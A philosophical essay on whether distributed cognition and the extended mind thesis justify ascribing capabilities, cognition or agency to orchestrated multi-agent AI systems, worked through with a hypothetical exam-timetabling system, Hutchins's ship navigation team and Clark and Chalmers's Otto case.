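# Distributed and extended cognition as grounds for ascribing capabilities to AI collectives

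## What is asked when a capability is ascribed to a group of AI models

The theories of distributed cognition and the extended mind both hold that thinking doesn't happen only inside individual heads. The theory of distributed cognition grew out of fieldwork on people who do a job together with instruments and written records, and it treats the whole working group as one cognitive system. The extended mind thesis comes from philosophy and holds that things outside a person's head, such as a notebook, can be parts of that person's mind. Both theories now bear on artificial intelligence because many AI systems combine several copies of a language model with tools, shared files and a coordinating program, and do things that no single part seems able to do. It is natural to say that the whole system has the capability, but it is less clear what that statement commits us to.

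A small hypothetical system has to draw up the exam timetable for a university with 300 courses and 9,000 students, so that no student has two exams at once. One copy of a language model, the planner, splits the job by faculty. Five more copies, the workers, each receive one faculty's enrolment lists and propose days and hours for its exams in a shared notes file. An ordinary program, without a language model, checks the notes against the full enrolment data and reports every clash, and the planner passes the clashes back to the workers concerned. Once the program finds no more clashes, a last copy, the writer, turns the notes into the finished timetable. The planner never handles an enrolment list. A student who takes courses in two faculties can have a clash that no single worker can detect. The checking program detects it but cannot propose a fix, and the writer only sets out what the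 notes already contain.

An instance is a running copy of the model with its own prompt and its own context (the text that the model has to work from at that moment). All seven instances may run on the same weights, the numerical parameters that result from training, and differ only in their contexts. The instances, the notes file and the checking program are all components of the system. The scaffold, or harness, consists of the prompts, programs, tools and memory that engineers build around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both words for the software that enables a model to act as an agent, whereas *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the additional software that gives the model access to particular tools and services. The wider sense is more useful for the timetable, since the prompts and the checking program both affect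 the output. An orchestrated system is one in which a scaffold or a coordinating instance divides work among several instances and combines their results.

Developers build such systems routinely. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates to subagents, a store that several agents read and write, and a generator whose output goes to a verifier and comes back with corrections. The timetable system combines all three, and Anthropic notes that production systems often mix patterns. The scale can be very different. In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can produce unbounded speeds in finite time, 88 hours after the first agents started work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system in one place and to the agents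 in another, and presents the result as evidence of progress in the company's models. These descriptions amount to the same thing in ordinary talk, but the system, the agents and the models are three different candidates for what has the capability.

### Capability and performance

Suppose the timetable system has produced one timetable without a clash. That performance does not yet show a capability in any demanding sense, because that term's enrolments may have been easy to schedule. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on AI agents, uses "capability" more broadly. In its usage, one completed run can demonstrate a capability but leaves open how often the system succeeds. The two uses differ only in wording as long as nobody infers a success rate from a single run.

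Failure is also a poor guide to what a system can do. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) borrow from linguistics the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion under particular constraints. A child may fail a psychological test because of the question's wording. Similarly, the timetable system may fail because a disk fault has damaged the notes file, which tells us little about what the system can do when the file is intact.

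Repeated trials are the usual remedy, but one still has to decide what to count. Anthropic distinguishes two measures. If p is the chance of success on one trial and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one success in k trials is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p at 75%, these are about 98% and 42% for three trials, and almost 100% and about 6% for ten. The first measure matters to a university that can discard bad timetables, and the second to one that publishes whatever it receives. The checking program lets the system discard its own bad attempts. If the system makes up to ten independent attempts and keeps the one that passes, it will almost always deliver a good timetable, even though a single attempt fails a quarter of the time. The system's reliability therefore depends on whether the checker counts as part of it.

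A capability in this sense is a disposition, a property that a thing has in virtue of what it would do in certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the everyday example of a glass, which has the disposition to shatter when struck. A glass that stands in a cupboard for fifty years and never breaks was fragile all along. Smart, in *Extended X*, a philosophical paper on dispositions and cognition, places capacities in the same class: they are powers of an object to bring about some state of affairs, such as the solution of a multiplication problem, and a performance is evidence that the object has the power. To say that the system can timetable examinations is then to say that it would produce a timetable without clashes if someone gave it enrolment lists of a certain size, with its usual components in working order and a certain budget of computation.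 (How exactly to spell out that "would" is a matter of dispute in the theory of abilities.)

The glass still exists between blows, but between runs the timetable system has no planner, workers or writer, only stored weights, the scaffold's code and perhaps some old files. Smart raises the same difficulty about a person who multiplies with pen and paper: the combination of person, pen and paper exists only during the calculation, so most of the time there is no such system to have the capacity. Smart concludes that the capacity belongs to the person. The timetable system has no such person, so one has to ascribe the disposition to something else that lasts, either the model or the standing arrangement from which the instances can start again.

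### Three claims about the same system

Someone who says the timetable system can schedule examinations may be making any of three claims, and can easily argue for a weak one and then rely on a strong one.

The outcome claim is that the system reliably produces the result under stated conditions. To test it, one gives the system many fresh enrolment lists and counts the clashes. The instances' own reports of success are not evidence for the claim. Anthropic illustrates this with a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. If the claim holds, the system has a capability in the outcome sense, as a dishwasher does, whatever goes on inside it.

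The process claim adds that the system gets its result through one cognitive process that runs through its components. On this view, the planner's division of the job, the workers' proposals, the entries in the notes file and the clash reports are stages of a single piece of problem-solving, like the steps of a mental calculation. This claim can be false even if the outcome claim is true. Each instance might do its own thinking, if instances think at all, and hand over a finished product, so that there are seven episodes of thought with messages passed between them. Or the components might together carry out a computation that isn't thinking. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, which examines distributed cognition as applied to groups of people and their tools, distinguishes these possibilities. Such a group may compute by creating, transforming and passing on representations,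 and even philosophers who confine cognition to the head can accept that it does. Tracing how an entry moves from a worker to the notes file to the checker therefore supports the claim that the system computes, but a further argument is needed to show that the computation is cognition.

The agent claim, which is stronger still, is that the system is itself a thinker or agent that acts on its own representations and goals. A timetable without clashes would then be the system's own goal, as well as what the university wants and the planner's prompt specifies. One can accept the process claim but reject this one, since a process that runs through many components might belong to just one of them, such as the planner, with the others as its resources. Blomberg treats the agency of the whole group as independent of the claim that thinking extends beyond skin and skull. But he also argues that distributed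 cognition requires group agency, because otherwise it is hard to say why the workings of a whole group should interest cognitive science and not just social science. If Blomberg is right, it is hard to ascribe thinking to the whole group on the basis of the process claim alone.

Each claim is stronger than the one before if they are read cumulatively, as accounts of how the system gets its results. The later claims do not guarantee success on their own, because a group could think as one and still produce bad timetables.

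Capability in the cognitive sense requires more than the outcome claim. The system itself must represent the problem and solve it by its own reasoning, memory or knowledge. Whether a system can do this without being an agent is disputed. Ascribing this kind of capability also requires a different kind of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels: behavioural evidence from test scores, representational evidence about what information researchers can decode from a model's internal activity, and mechanistic evidence that altering this information alters the behaviour. Good timetables are behavioural evidence. For language models working inside a harness and studied in interaction, the textbook lists little behavioural evidence of cognitive capacities such as theory of mind, and almost nothing at the other two levels. The case for ascribing a cognitive capability to an orchestrated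 system must therefore currently rest largely on philosophical argument.

### Two theories and their starting points

Distributed cognition is the approach of the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, best known for his study of a navigation team on a navy ship. Hutchins treats people, artifacts and procedures that work together as one cognitive system, and holds that cognition consists of creating, transforming and propagating representations, wherever this happens. Blomberg reports that Hutchins describes the team as a whole as remembering and detecting errors, and means this literally. On this approach, the notes file in the timetable case is part of the medium in which the system thinks, and the system detects its own error when the checking program reports a clash.

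The extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, concerns individuals. It holds that something outside the head can be part of a person's mind if it plays a role in that person's thinking that would count as cognitive if the brain filled it. A notebook that its owner consults reliably may therefore be part of the owner's memory. Applying the thesis to the timetable requires first identifying the individual. The planner is the obvious candidate. The notes file would then be part of the planner's memory, and the checking program would be part of its means of finding mistakes.

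The main difference between the theories is that the extended mind thesis starts from an individual and extends that individual's mind outward, while distributed cognition starts from the whole working system. Smart's test is to identify what has the ability, then check whether the mechanism behind it reaches beyond that thing's borders. In multiplication on paper, the person has the ability and the paper lies outside the person, so the cognition is extended. In navigation, the ship has the ability and everything that contributes to it is on board, so the cognition is distributed but not extended. The machinery of the timetable system is the same on either description, and the choice between them depends on whether the planner is a real centre. Smart credits the person with the multiplication because the person starts the routine, controls how it unfolds and takes the credit or blame. The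 planner has some of that control, but the scaffold starts and stops it, and the planner may run on the same weights as the workers that would count as its tools.

### The unit of analysis in AI research

AI researchers now raise this question too, usually by asking what the unit of analysis is, meaning what one has to study to explain a result. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a survey of memory, skills and harness engineering, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write that researchers first treated capabilities as properties of a model's weights, then of its prompts and context, and increasingly treat them as properties of the infrastructure around the model. They attribute many of the largest gains in reliability to changes in that infrastructure, with the model left as it was. Zhu and Cai define the unit as a configured system made up of the model, the harness, the environment in which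 it acts, and the user or institution that delegates the task. They point to work on programming agents in which redesigning the set of commands and feedback changed the results of an unchanged model. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same point with Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where adding steps of explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

These findings are good evidence that a score belongs to a configuration rather than to the weights. They do not show who or what is thinking. Blomberg, following the philosopher Robert Rupert, observes that the unit of analysis can be wider than the thinker. We may have to study a person's tools to understand their thinking, even if all of it happens in their head. Zhou and colleagues say that they adopt the engineering insight of distributed and extended cognition without its stronger claims about what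 exists. But later in the same survey, they write that an agent's operative intelligence is distributed across parameters, memory stores, skills and tools. Taken literally, that is the process claim, while the reliability gains they cite support only the outcome claim.

There are several views about what else is being claimed when a group is said to have a capability. Hutchins holds that the team thinks. Those who follow Clark and Chalmers would say that an individual mind has extended to include the components around it. Some philosophers hold that groups have cognition and goals of their own, and others that groups solve problems without being thinkers. One can also ascribe an ability to the system without making any claim about cognition, or ascribe the capability to the underlying model and treat the scaffold as a way of eliciting it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the components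 really lack the capability when they work alone, where the system ends, and who supplied its method.

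## Distributed cognition and the ship navigation team

The fullest defence of the claim that a working team thinks is a study of ship navigation, *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995). Hutchins boarded a US Navy ship in 1984 to study how individuals think at work. He concluded only after his first period at sea that what mattered was how the thinking was distributed across several people. He argues that groups, depending on how they are organized, must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members.

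### The fix cycle

One sailor navigates alone for most of a voyage. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that a team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, or sails anywhere else with little room to manoeuvre, because the work may then be more than any one person can do. On the ship in the book, a helicopter carrier, a team of up to ten usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes.

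In *Review Symposium*, Bazerman (1996) describes the cycle as starting from three landmarks the team has already identified. Two sailors stand on opposite sides of the ship. When they get the signal over the telephone circuit, they sight the landmarks through alidades, telescopic sights with a compass scale, and read each landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees. They report the bearings over the same circuit to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in the bearing log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws the corresponding line on the chart. The ship lies inside the small triangle the three lines form. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the water's depth, and from time to time the team compares the visual fix with radar and other readings.

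The geometry explains the triangle. Suppose the ship is at an unknown point, x miles east and y miles north of some reference point, and a landmark is at the known point (a, b). If the landmark's bearing is θ, measured clockwise from north, then

(a − x) cos θ = (b − y) sin θ.

This equation describes a line through the landmark, and the ship is somewhere on that line. Two bearings give two equations for the two unknowns, which is enough unless the lines are parallel. The third bearing serves as a check, since an error in any one of them makes the triangle larger. At a distance of two nautical miles, an error of one degree shifts a line by about 65 metres. The plotter draws the lines with a tool and finds the solution where they cross, without anyone on the bridge solving the equations.

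In a passage that Blomberg quotes, Hutchins writes that each step in fixing the ship's position is trivial for the person who performs it, and that the steps in their proper order constitute the computation. A direction in the world becomes an angle on a scale, then a spoken number, then digits in a log and finally a pencil line. Each conversion is a small operation that an observer can watch. Hutchins also argues that a tool gives its user a different problem, such as reading a scale or lining up two marks, which people are good at. In his view, it doesn't amplify the user's abilities.

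Hutchins also makes a more ambitious claim about early cognitive science, which modelled the mind as a device that manipulates symbols according to rules. He argues that this model literally describes what a navigation team does with its instruments and written marks, but only metaphorically describes what happens in a head. In his account, cognitive scientists observed people working with such systems and attributed the properties of the whole system to the individual alone. *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* repeats the book's description of this as a "fundamental category error". If he is right, the team fits the standard model of cognition better than the individual does.

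But one could draw the opposite conclusion. If symbol manipulation happens in teams but perhaps not inside people's heads, it may not be what makes something a thinker. Blomberg likewise suspects that a computational perspective may be missing something important, because it extends the notion of mind to groups so easily.

### Evidence beyond the fix cycle

An airliner's wings need a different shape for slow flight, so as the plane slows to land, the crew extends the flaps and slats in stages, each near a speed that depends on the plane's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the pilots of a mid-sized jet, the MD-80, keep track of these speeds. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a display, opens a booklet to the card for that weight, posts it where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Both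 pilots then slide small pointers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their own airspeed dials. On the 122,000-pound card, the speeds are 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. Later, when the crew is much busier, the pilot flying only has to see the needle approach a bug and call for the next setting.

Hutchins rejects the usual description of the bugs as memory aids, because they don't change the pilots' memories but make fewer demands on them. With the bugs, a pilot judges whether two marks are close together instead of recalling a number, reading the dial and comparing the two. Hutchins concludes that the bugs are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers. By "memory" he means the creation, inside a system, of a representational state that is saved and later used to organize activity. The cockpit has a memory in that sense, but so does a kitchen where the cook has set a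 timer. A sceptic can accept all the observations and say that the pilots have marked their dials so that they don't have to remember, but would still have to grant that a complete theory of the pilots' own memories wouldn't explain how the flaps come out at the right speed.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a navigation team responded when an engineering failure disabled an important piece of navigational equipment as their large ship was entering harbour. The team tried various ways of doing the calculations and sharing the work, rather chaotically, before settling into a stable arrangement of the kind one would hope a designer might produce. Hutchins allows that some of the response came from conscious reflection, but says the division of mental work arose without it, as individuals adapted to what looked to them like local demands. He argues that the organization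 discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

This is better evidence for the thesis than the fix cycle, which follows a procedure developed over a long tradition and can be carried out by a lone navigator. But "discovered" is a strong word, because local adjustments can add up to a good arrangement without anything representing it. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a hostile review of the book, Shalizi recalls Friedrich Hayek's observation that markets perform a kind of calculation that the people trading in them cannot, yet few would infer from this that a market has a mind.

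Hutchins also ran computer simulations of groups that have to interpret evidence. Each member is a connectionist network, a set of simple units that excite or inhibit one another until the network settles on an interpretation. In passages that *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020) reprints from the book, he restarts the same community repeatedly, making the members more persuasive to one another each time. They then rush in groups to the available interpretations and respond only a little to further evidence. Without communication, each network still has confirmation bias, but different networks can reach different interpretations if they differ in their built-in constraints, available evidence or starting states. Hutchins concludes that more communication isn't always better. He also cites an experiment in which Buckhout asked groups of witnesses to agree on a description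 of a suspect. The joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but contained significantly more incorrect and stereotyped details.

The simulations show that a change in communication alone can change what the same members conclude together. The thesis about organization depends on this, so Shalizi's view that the simulations do nothing for the argument seems too harsh. They give less support to the idea that the group has a mind, since one can also describe the result as many biased members pushing each other in the same direction. Hutchins himself says only "perhaps" when he asks whether communication in a real community could ever be rich enough to have this effect.

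### Four claims and the weight on one of them

Blomberg separates four claims in Hutchins's approach. The ethnography claim is that cognitive science has an inadequate idea of what minds do, and that observing people at work can supply a better one. The computation claim is that a group with its tools is a computational system, which cognitive science should take as a unit of study. The extended claim is that cognitive processes can include things outside a person's body. The stronger agency claim is that the whole group can have a form of agency and can itself remember, perceive and reason. Hutchins attributes perception, self-reflection and confirmation bias to the navigation team, as well as memory and error detection.

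The fix cycle is good evidence that the team computes. Before resorting to agency, Blomberg looks for another reason why cognitive science should study the team as a whole. One possible reason is that individual thinking depends heavily on its surroundings. He considers a control room on the London Underground, where staff constantly monitor each other out of the corner of their eyes and shape their actions so that colleagues can follow them. This is a good reason to study the skills that make such coordination possible, but those skills belong to individual staff members.

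The extended claim doesn't cover the whole team either. It might if the team were one densely connected unit, but Hutchins draws boundaries where the density of interaction falls steeply. This would seem to divide the team at the telephone circuit, which carries little more than bearings and landmark names. Clark looks instead for inner and outer processes that are closely interwoven over time. A whole team might have these, but Blomberg wonders whether that matters when there is no person at the level of the team to whom the processes belong. He therefore concludes that the computation claim depends on the agency claim. If the team is an agent, its computations are plausibly its thinking.

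Blomberg doesn't say whether the team is an agent, but he tentatively suggests what would make the idea intelligible. The system would have to compute with representations that are not representations for any of its members. An explanation in terms of the members alone would then probably be inadequate. Shalizi looks for the same thing in the book and doesn't find it. In Shalizi's view the chart is an external representation for the sailor in charge of the watch, and not an internal one for the ship, and nothing in the study resists being assigned to a single person. Brains are different, since nobody can assign an idea to a particular neuron. (Rupert doubts more generally that the numbers and lines that pass through a team are mental representations at all.)

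The fix cycle fails this standard because the plotter understands what the triangle means. The new division of labour after the breakdown comes closer, since at first nobody on the team had thought of it. But it was an arrangement of work, and Hutchins's evidence doesn't show that anything in the system represented it before the participants did.

Ronald Giere keeps the term "distributed cognition" but drops most of the controversial claims that come with it. *Friends at last?* (Toon 2014) lists him among those who hope the approach can bring together cognitive and social theories of science, which makes it natural to ask where knowledge comes from. On Giere's view, as Blomberg reports it, a system is cognitive if it produces knowledge, and the navigation team does so each time it fixes the ship's position. But he places the knowledge itself in the plotter's head, and perhaps in one or two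 others, rather than on the chart or across the team. Giere objects to saying that such systems believe or remember, because those are everyday words with an established use, whereas "cognition" is mainly a specialists' term that cognitive science is free to define.

This avoids the need for a group agent. Critics can reply that the new definition is arbitrary, and also redundant because the social sciences already have ways to study organizations. Under this definition, Giere's system has a capability in the outcome sense because it produces knowledge, but the people in it are the ones who know.

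### The timetable as a fix cycle

Most of the steps on the bridge have a counterpart in the system that schedules university exams.

| Function | On the ship | In the timetable system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Landmarks | Enrolment lists |
| Dividing the work | Each bearing taker gets certain landmarks | The planner gives each worker one faculty |
| First representation | A bearing read through an alidade | A worker's proposed days and hours |
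| Channel | Telephone circuit | Messages and file access that the scaffold provides |
| Shared record | Bearing log | Notes file |
| Combining the parts | The plotter draws lines on the chart | The program compares all the notes with the full enrolment data |
| Sign of error | A large triangle | A clash report |
| Repetition | A new fix every few minutes | A new round of corrections after each report |
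| Result | A position for the officer who directs the ship | A timetable that the writer sets out |

The mapping is close enough to carry over the claim that the whole system computes, but it is weaker for the claim that each step is trivial. A worker who schedules one faculty's exams already does a small version of the whole job, whereas taking a bearing is not a small version of fixing the ship's position. The closest parallel to the fix cycle is the removal of clashes between faculties, where a worker moves one exam in response to a report. Each correction is simple, and the whole sequence produces a timetable without clashes.

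A lone navigator can fix the ship's position, but near land the fixes have to come too quickly for one person. The team adds the capability to fix the position every three minutes in a harbour.

### Sailors and copies of a model

Hutchins says in the book that he makes no special commitment about the computations inside individuals, except that they are part of a larger computation. Blomberg notes that Christine Halverson, a former student of Hutchins, allows for systems that contain no individuals. The theory therefore doesn't exclude a system made of language models. But the navigation team relies on its members having properties that we can't assume model instances have.

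Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the navigation teams they observed, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all the errors themselves, so few showed in the output. To catch an error, a person needs access to it, knowledge of the process, attention and a suitable perspective. The navy's career structure happens to bring access and knowledge together. Novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering data, and later move on to processing it, so whoever receives a wrong bearing has usually taken bearings and knows how they go wrong.

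Instances that run on the same weights have extremely similar skills, since any of them could do another's job if given the other's prompt and files. But they may lack different perspectives. On the ship, the sailor who reads a bearing often treats it as just three digits, whereas the plotter has to recover the direction they represent and so notices different errors. In Hutchins's simulations, diversity comes from built-in constraints, evidence and starting states. Copies of one model share the same built-in constraints, so they can differ only in their evidence and starting states, which come from their contexts. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of enrolment record, all five workers may misread it, and another copy that reviews their work may not notice the error. The checking program is valuable partly because it isn't a copy. The simulations also suggest that letting the workers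 read each other's proposals too early could remove what diversity their contexts provide.

Sailors know what the numbers are for, but they often don't use this knowledge. Seifert and Hutchins observed that bearing takers tend to act as meter readers and miss errors they could have caught by thinking about direction. They suggest showing the full 360 degrees on the instrument as a reminder, but warn that expectations might then influence the reading. The designer of the timetable system faces a similar trade-off when deciding how much to tell a worker about the other faculties. The sailors' understanding matters most outside their official duties, since each team member seems to take responsibility for every part of the process he can contribute to. A worker in the timetable system has only the information about the rest of the process that is in its context, or what it can guess from that.

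The team also has to train replacements, because experienced people leave. Novices learn from their own errors and from watching others correct theirs, so the work of navigating the ship also trains the next plotter. By default, the timetable system doesn't learn this way. When a run ends, a worker whose proposals caused forty clashes is gone, and the model's weights are unchanged. The scaffold could save a file of lessons for later runs, but most of the workers' skill comes from training done outside the system. The navigation team is therefore a better candidate than the timetable system for being the lasting bearer of its capability, because it maintains much of that capability through its own work.

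These differences do not undermine the claim that the timetable system computes, because that claim requires only that the system's components transform and pass on representations. The differences matter more for the claim about agency and for Giere's view, which requires someone who knows.

### Who knows the timetable

On the ship, the plotter knows the position and can also judge from the size of the triangle how good the fix is. No component of the timetable system is in quite the same situation. The planner has seen the clash reports but never an enrolment list. The checking program has compared every student's courses with the schedule, but it is an ordinary program, and few people would be tempted to say it believes anything. The writer has the finished notes in its context and could say when the chemistry exam takes place. If instances can know things at all, the writer may know the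 timetable much as the plotter knows the position. But it can't tell from the notes whether the timetable is free of clashes. It has to rely on the program's report for that, if the scaffold passes the report on.

If instances can't know anything, no one in the system fills the plotter's role, and the university official who reads the timetable is the first to know it. Following Giere, one could still call the system cognitive because it gives a person knowledge, but by that reasoning an automatic weather station would be cognitive too. One could instead count the official as part of the system, but then the cognitive system would include more than the instances and their program.

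The lack of a knower also does not show that the system itself knows. Blomberg's suggestion does not settle this. Entries in the notes file would be representations that are not representations for any member, but so are figures in a spreadsheet that recalculates overnight. His suggestion was meant for systems whose members think, where a representation that none of them has would be significant. Anyone applying it to instances must first decide whether the instances are members in that sense or only parts.

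## The extended mind thesis and AI systems with memory and tools

We can apply the extended mind thesis to the timetable system without deciding whether the instances are members of a group. If the planner is a thinker whose mind includes the notes file and the checking program, then the planner, as an individual, has the capability that seemed to belong to no one in particular.

### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

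*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Kirsh and Maglio, cited in the paper, calculated that a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so pressing it replaces some of the imagining. Clark and Chalmers then describe a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They consider rotation by the implant to be as cognitive as rotation in imagination, and see no reason to treat rotation by the button differently just because it happens outside the skull.

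The general rule, called the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it functions as a process we would readily call cognitive if it were done in the head. The outside process doesn't have to be conscious, since much of what goes on in the head, such as retrieving a memory, isn't conscious either.

Clark and Chalmers extend this claim from processing to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory and ready for use. Clark and Chalmers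 argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the information there was ready for use in the same way.

Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. They argue that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and that nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written "51st Street" in his notebook. The twin walks to the wrong street, so on their view the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

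Four features of the case make the notebook's entries count as Otto's beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he consciously endorsed each entry earlier. Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial but doubt that past endorsement is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs subliminally. Access need not be constant, since Otto is without his notebook in the shower just as Inga is without access to her memory when she sleeps.

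### Aids that do not resemble memory

A notebook is not much like human memory. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, and a notebook has no such bias. Wheeler, in *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition*, regards such effects as accidental features of human memory and warns against using them to define memory in general.

Richard Menary and John Sutton go further and drop the requirement of resemblance. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler 2025) describes their "second-wave" version, in which an outside aid can extend thinking by complementing the brain, doing something the brain does badly or not at all. Osler's example, from the work of Evelyn Tribble, is the actors of the Globe Theatre, who used the stage, props and diagrams of the plot to help them remember an enormous number of parts. The stage is nothing like a memory in the head, but the actors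 could hardly have managed without it.

This version suits AI systems better, since a calculator is useful to a language model because it works differently. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) repeats a 2020 report that GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10 but answered 50,000 when asked to solve x + 40,000 = 100,000. Smart, Clowes and Clark couldn't reproduce the error with a later ChatGPT, but there is still reason to give exact work to an exact tool. The checking program complements the workers in the same way, since it does the tedious comparing and leaves them to invent alternatives.

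The disadvantage is that almost any useful object complements its user somehow. Osler therefore follows Richard Heersmink and others in treating extension as a matter of degree. The degree depends, among other things, on how much information flows between user and aid, how durable the connection is, how far the user trusts the aid and how much it changes the user's thinking. Otto's notebook scores high on these measures and a weekend visitor's metro map low. This approach seems sensible for notebooks and maps, but it makes it harder to answer yes or no when someone asks whether the planner itself can schedule the exams.

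### A language model with an outside memory

Smart and colleagues, including Clark, who co-wrote the original paper, applied the thesis to a system they had built called Digital Andy. It answers questions about Clark's philosophy using 58 of his publications, which total about 980,000 words. The Digital Andy App converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It puts either 20 paragraphs or five longer sections into the prompt, followed by the question, and a version of GPT-3.5 writes the answer. The system resembles Otto and his notebook, with the model's weights corresponding to his brain and the database to the notebook.

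The model answered 20 questions with and without the retrieved passages. With a standard prompt and no passages, it didn't recognize Clark's word "wideware" and took "Who is Otto?" as a question about a German name. When the prompt told it to impersonate Clark, it got both right, again without passages. Some of the information in the database must therefore already have been in the model's weights, whereas readers normally assume that the museum's address is in Otto's notebook and not in his brain.

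Smart and colleagues don't think that this redundancy matters much. If Inga used a notebook as Otto does, it would play the same part in her life, even though she could have remembered the address. What matters is whether the model uses the passages it receives, and there is some evidence that it does. When asked about the "Dark Room Problem", the model mentioned the connection with predictive processing, a theory of the brain prominent in Clark's work, only when it was given passages. The evidence is rather thin, since they took only the first answer to each question and judged the quality informally.

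Control is the more serious difficulty. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the App selects the passages and hands them to the model. The App also receives the question and delivers the answer. One could therefore describe the model as part of the App's extended processing just as well as the reverse. Smart, the lead author, concludes that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, though the three authors differ on how much weight to give control.

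Many newer systems let the model decide when to search, and according to the paper, this largely removes the difficulty. The scaffold still carries out the search and returns the result, but this needn't count against extension, since Otto could ask a friend to read to him from the notebook. It would count against extension if the scaffold independently selected what the planner sees.

### One instance with three tools

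Suppose the planner has a notes file, a web search tool and a calculator. The thesis is usually stated in terms of skin and skull, which doesn't help here because, as *Extended X* points out, AI systems have no skin. We can reasonably draw an instance's boundary around the running model and its context. The three tools are then outside it, and Clark and Chalmers's conditions apply as follows.

| Condition | Notes file | Search tool | Calculator |
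|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly consulted when relevant | Depends on the scaffold and the prompt | Usually fails | Depends on the prompt and the model's training |
| Easily available | Holds while the scaffold gives access | Holds for the tool, but not always for the information | Holds |
| Automatically trusted | Depends on who can write to the file | Fails if the planner is careful | Holds |
| Endorsed in the past | Holds at most for the planner's own entries | Fails | Does not apply, because it stores no beliefs |

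The case for counting a tool as part of the planner's mind is strongest for the calculator, though as part of a process rather than a store of beliefs. If the planner always uses it for sums and never questions the result, it plays roughly the same role for the planner as the rotation button does for the Tetris player. The case is weakest for the search tool, because the planner answers many questions from its weights without searching and has good reason to doubt what it finds. Clark and Chalmers similarly expect the internet to fail several of their criteria for most people.

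The notes file is the closest thing to Otto's notebook, but how the planner uses it depends on the design. If the scaffold copies the file into the planner's context before every step, the planner never acts without it but has no more control over its memory than Digital Andy had. If the planner has to open the file itself, it has that control but may act without looking. Stored information may also be hard to retrieve. When Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy about Clark's cat, Lolo, it found the answer when searching paragraphs but not when searching longer sections, because the single mention of the cat hardly affected the numbers representing a whole section.

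Good engineering makes the notes file a weaker candidate for extended memory, because it limits how far the planner trusts the file. Otto wrote every entry in his notebook, whereas five workers write to the notes file, and any of them may be wrong. A careful designer will therefore have the planner treat their entries as proposals. But the more the planner checks, the less the file resembles a memory, since people don't usually check what they remember. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of someone tampering with Otto's notebook, and decline to give a definite answer about what he then believes.

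The conditions also don't cover how long the believer lasts. Otto still exists to hold the belief when his notebook is closed, but the planner lasts for only one run. If the file survives until next term, a new instance will read entries that it never wrote or endorsed. If the believer were instead the model, which does last, it would hold every belief in the files of every system running the same weights, possibly thousands of them, and many of those beliefs would contradict each other. The thesis works best for a long run in which one instance keeps writing notes and returning to them.

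All of this assumes that the planner has a mind that can be extended. For readers who doubt it, Smart and colleagues suggest speaking of extended computation instead, and think their reasoning still holds. It probably does, but it then shows only that the planner and its file compute together, which few people would dispute.

### Coupling and parthood

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind thesis of the "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that something is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. They mock the thesis with a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract interacts closely with the muscle but is not part of it.

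The warning is useful for AI systems, where nearly every component exchanges messages with the others. A log of forty calls from the planner to the checking program is evidence only that the two are coupled. One proposed test of parthood, mutual manipulability, requires that changes to the part affect the whole and vice versa. It is less clear that the 1998 argument commits the fallacy. That argument rests on what the notebook does for Otto, and the close coupling matters because the notebook couldn't do this without it. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), maintains that the case against the thesis fails.

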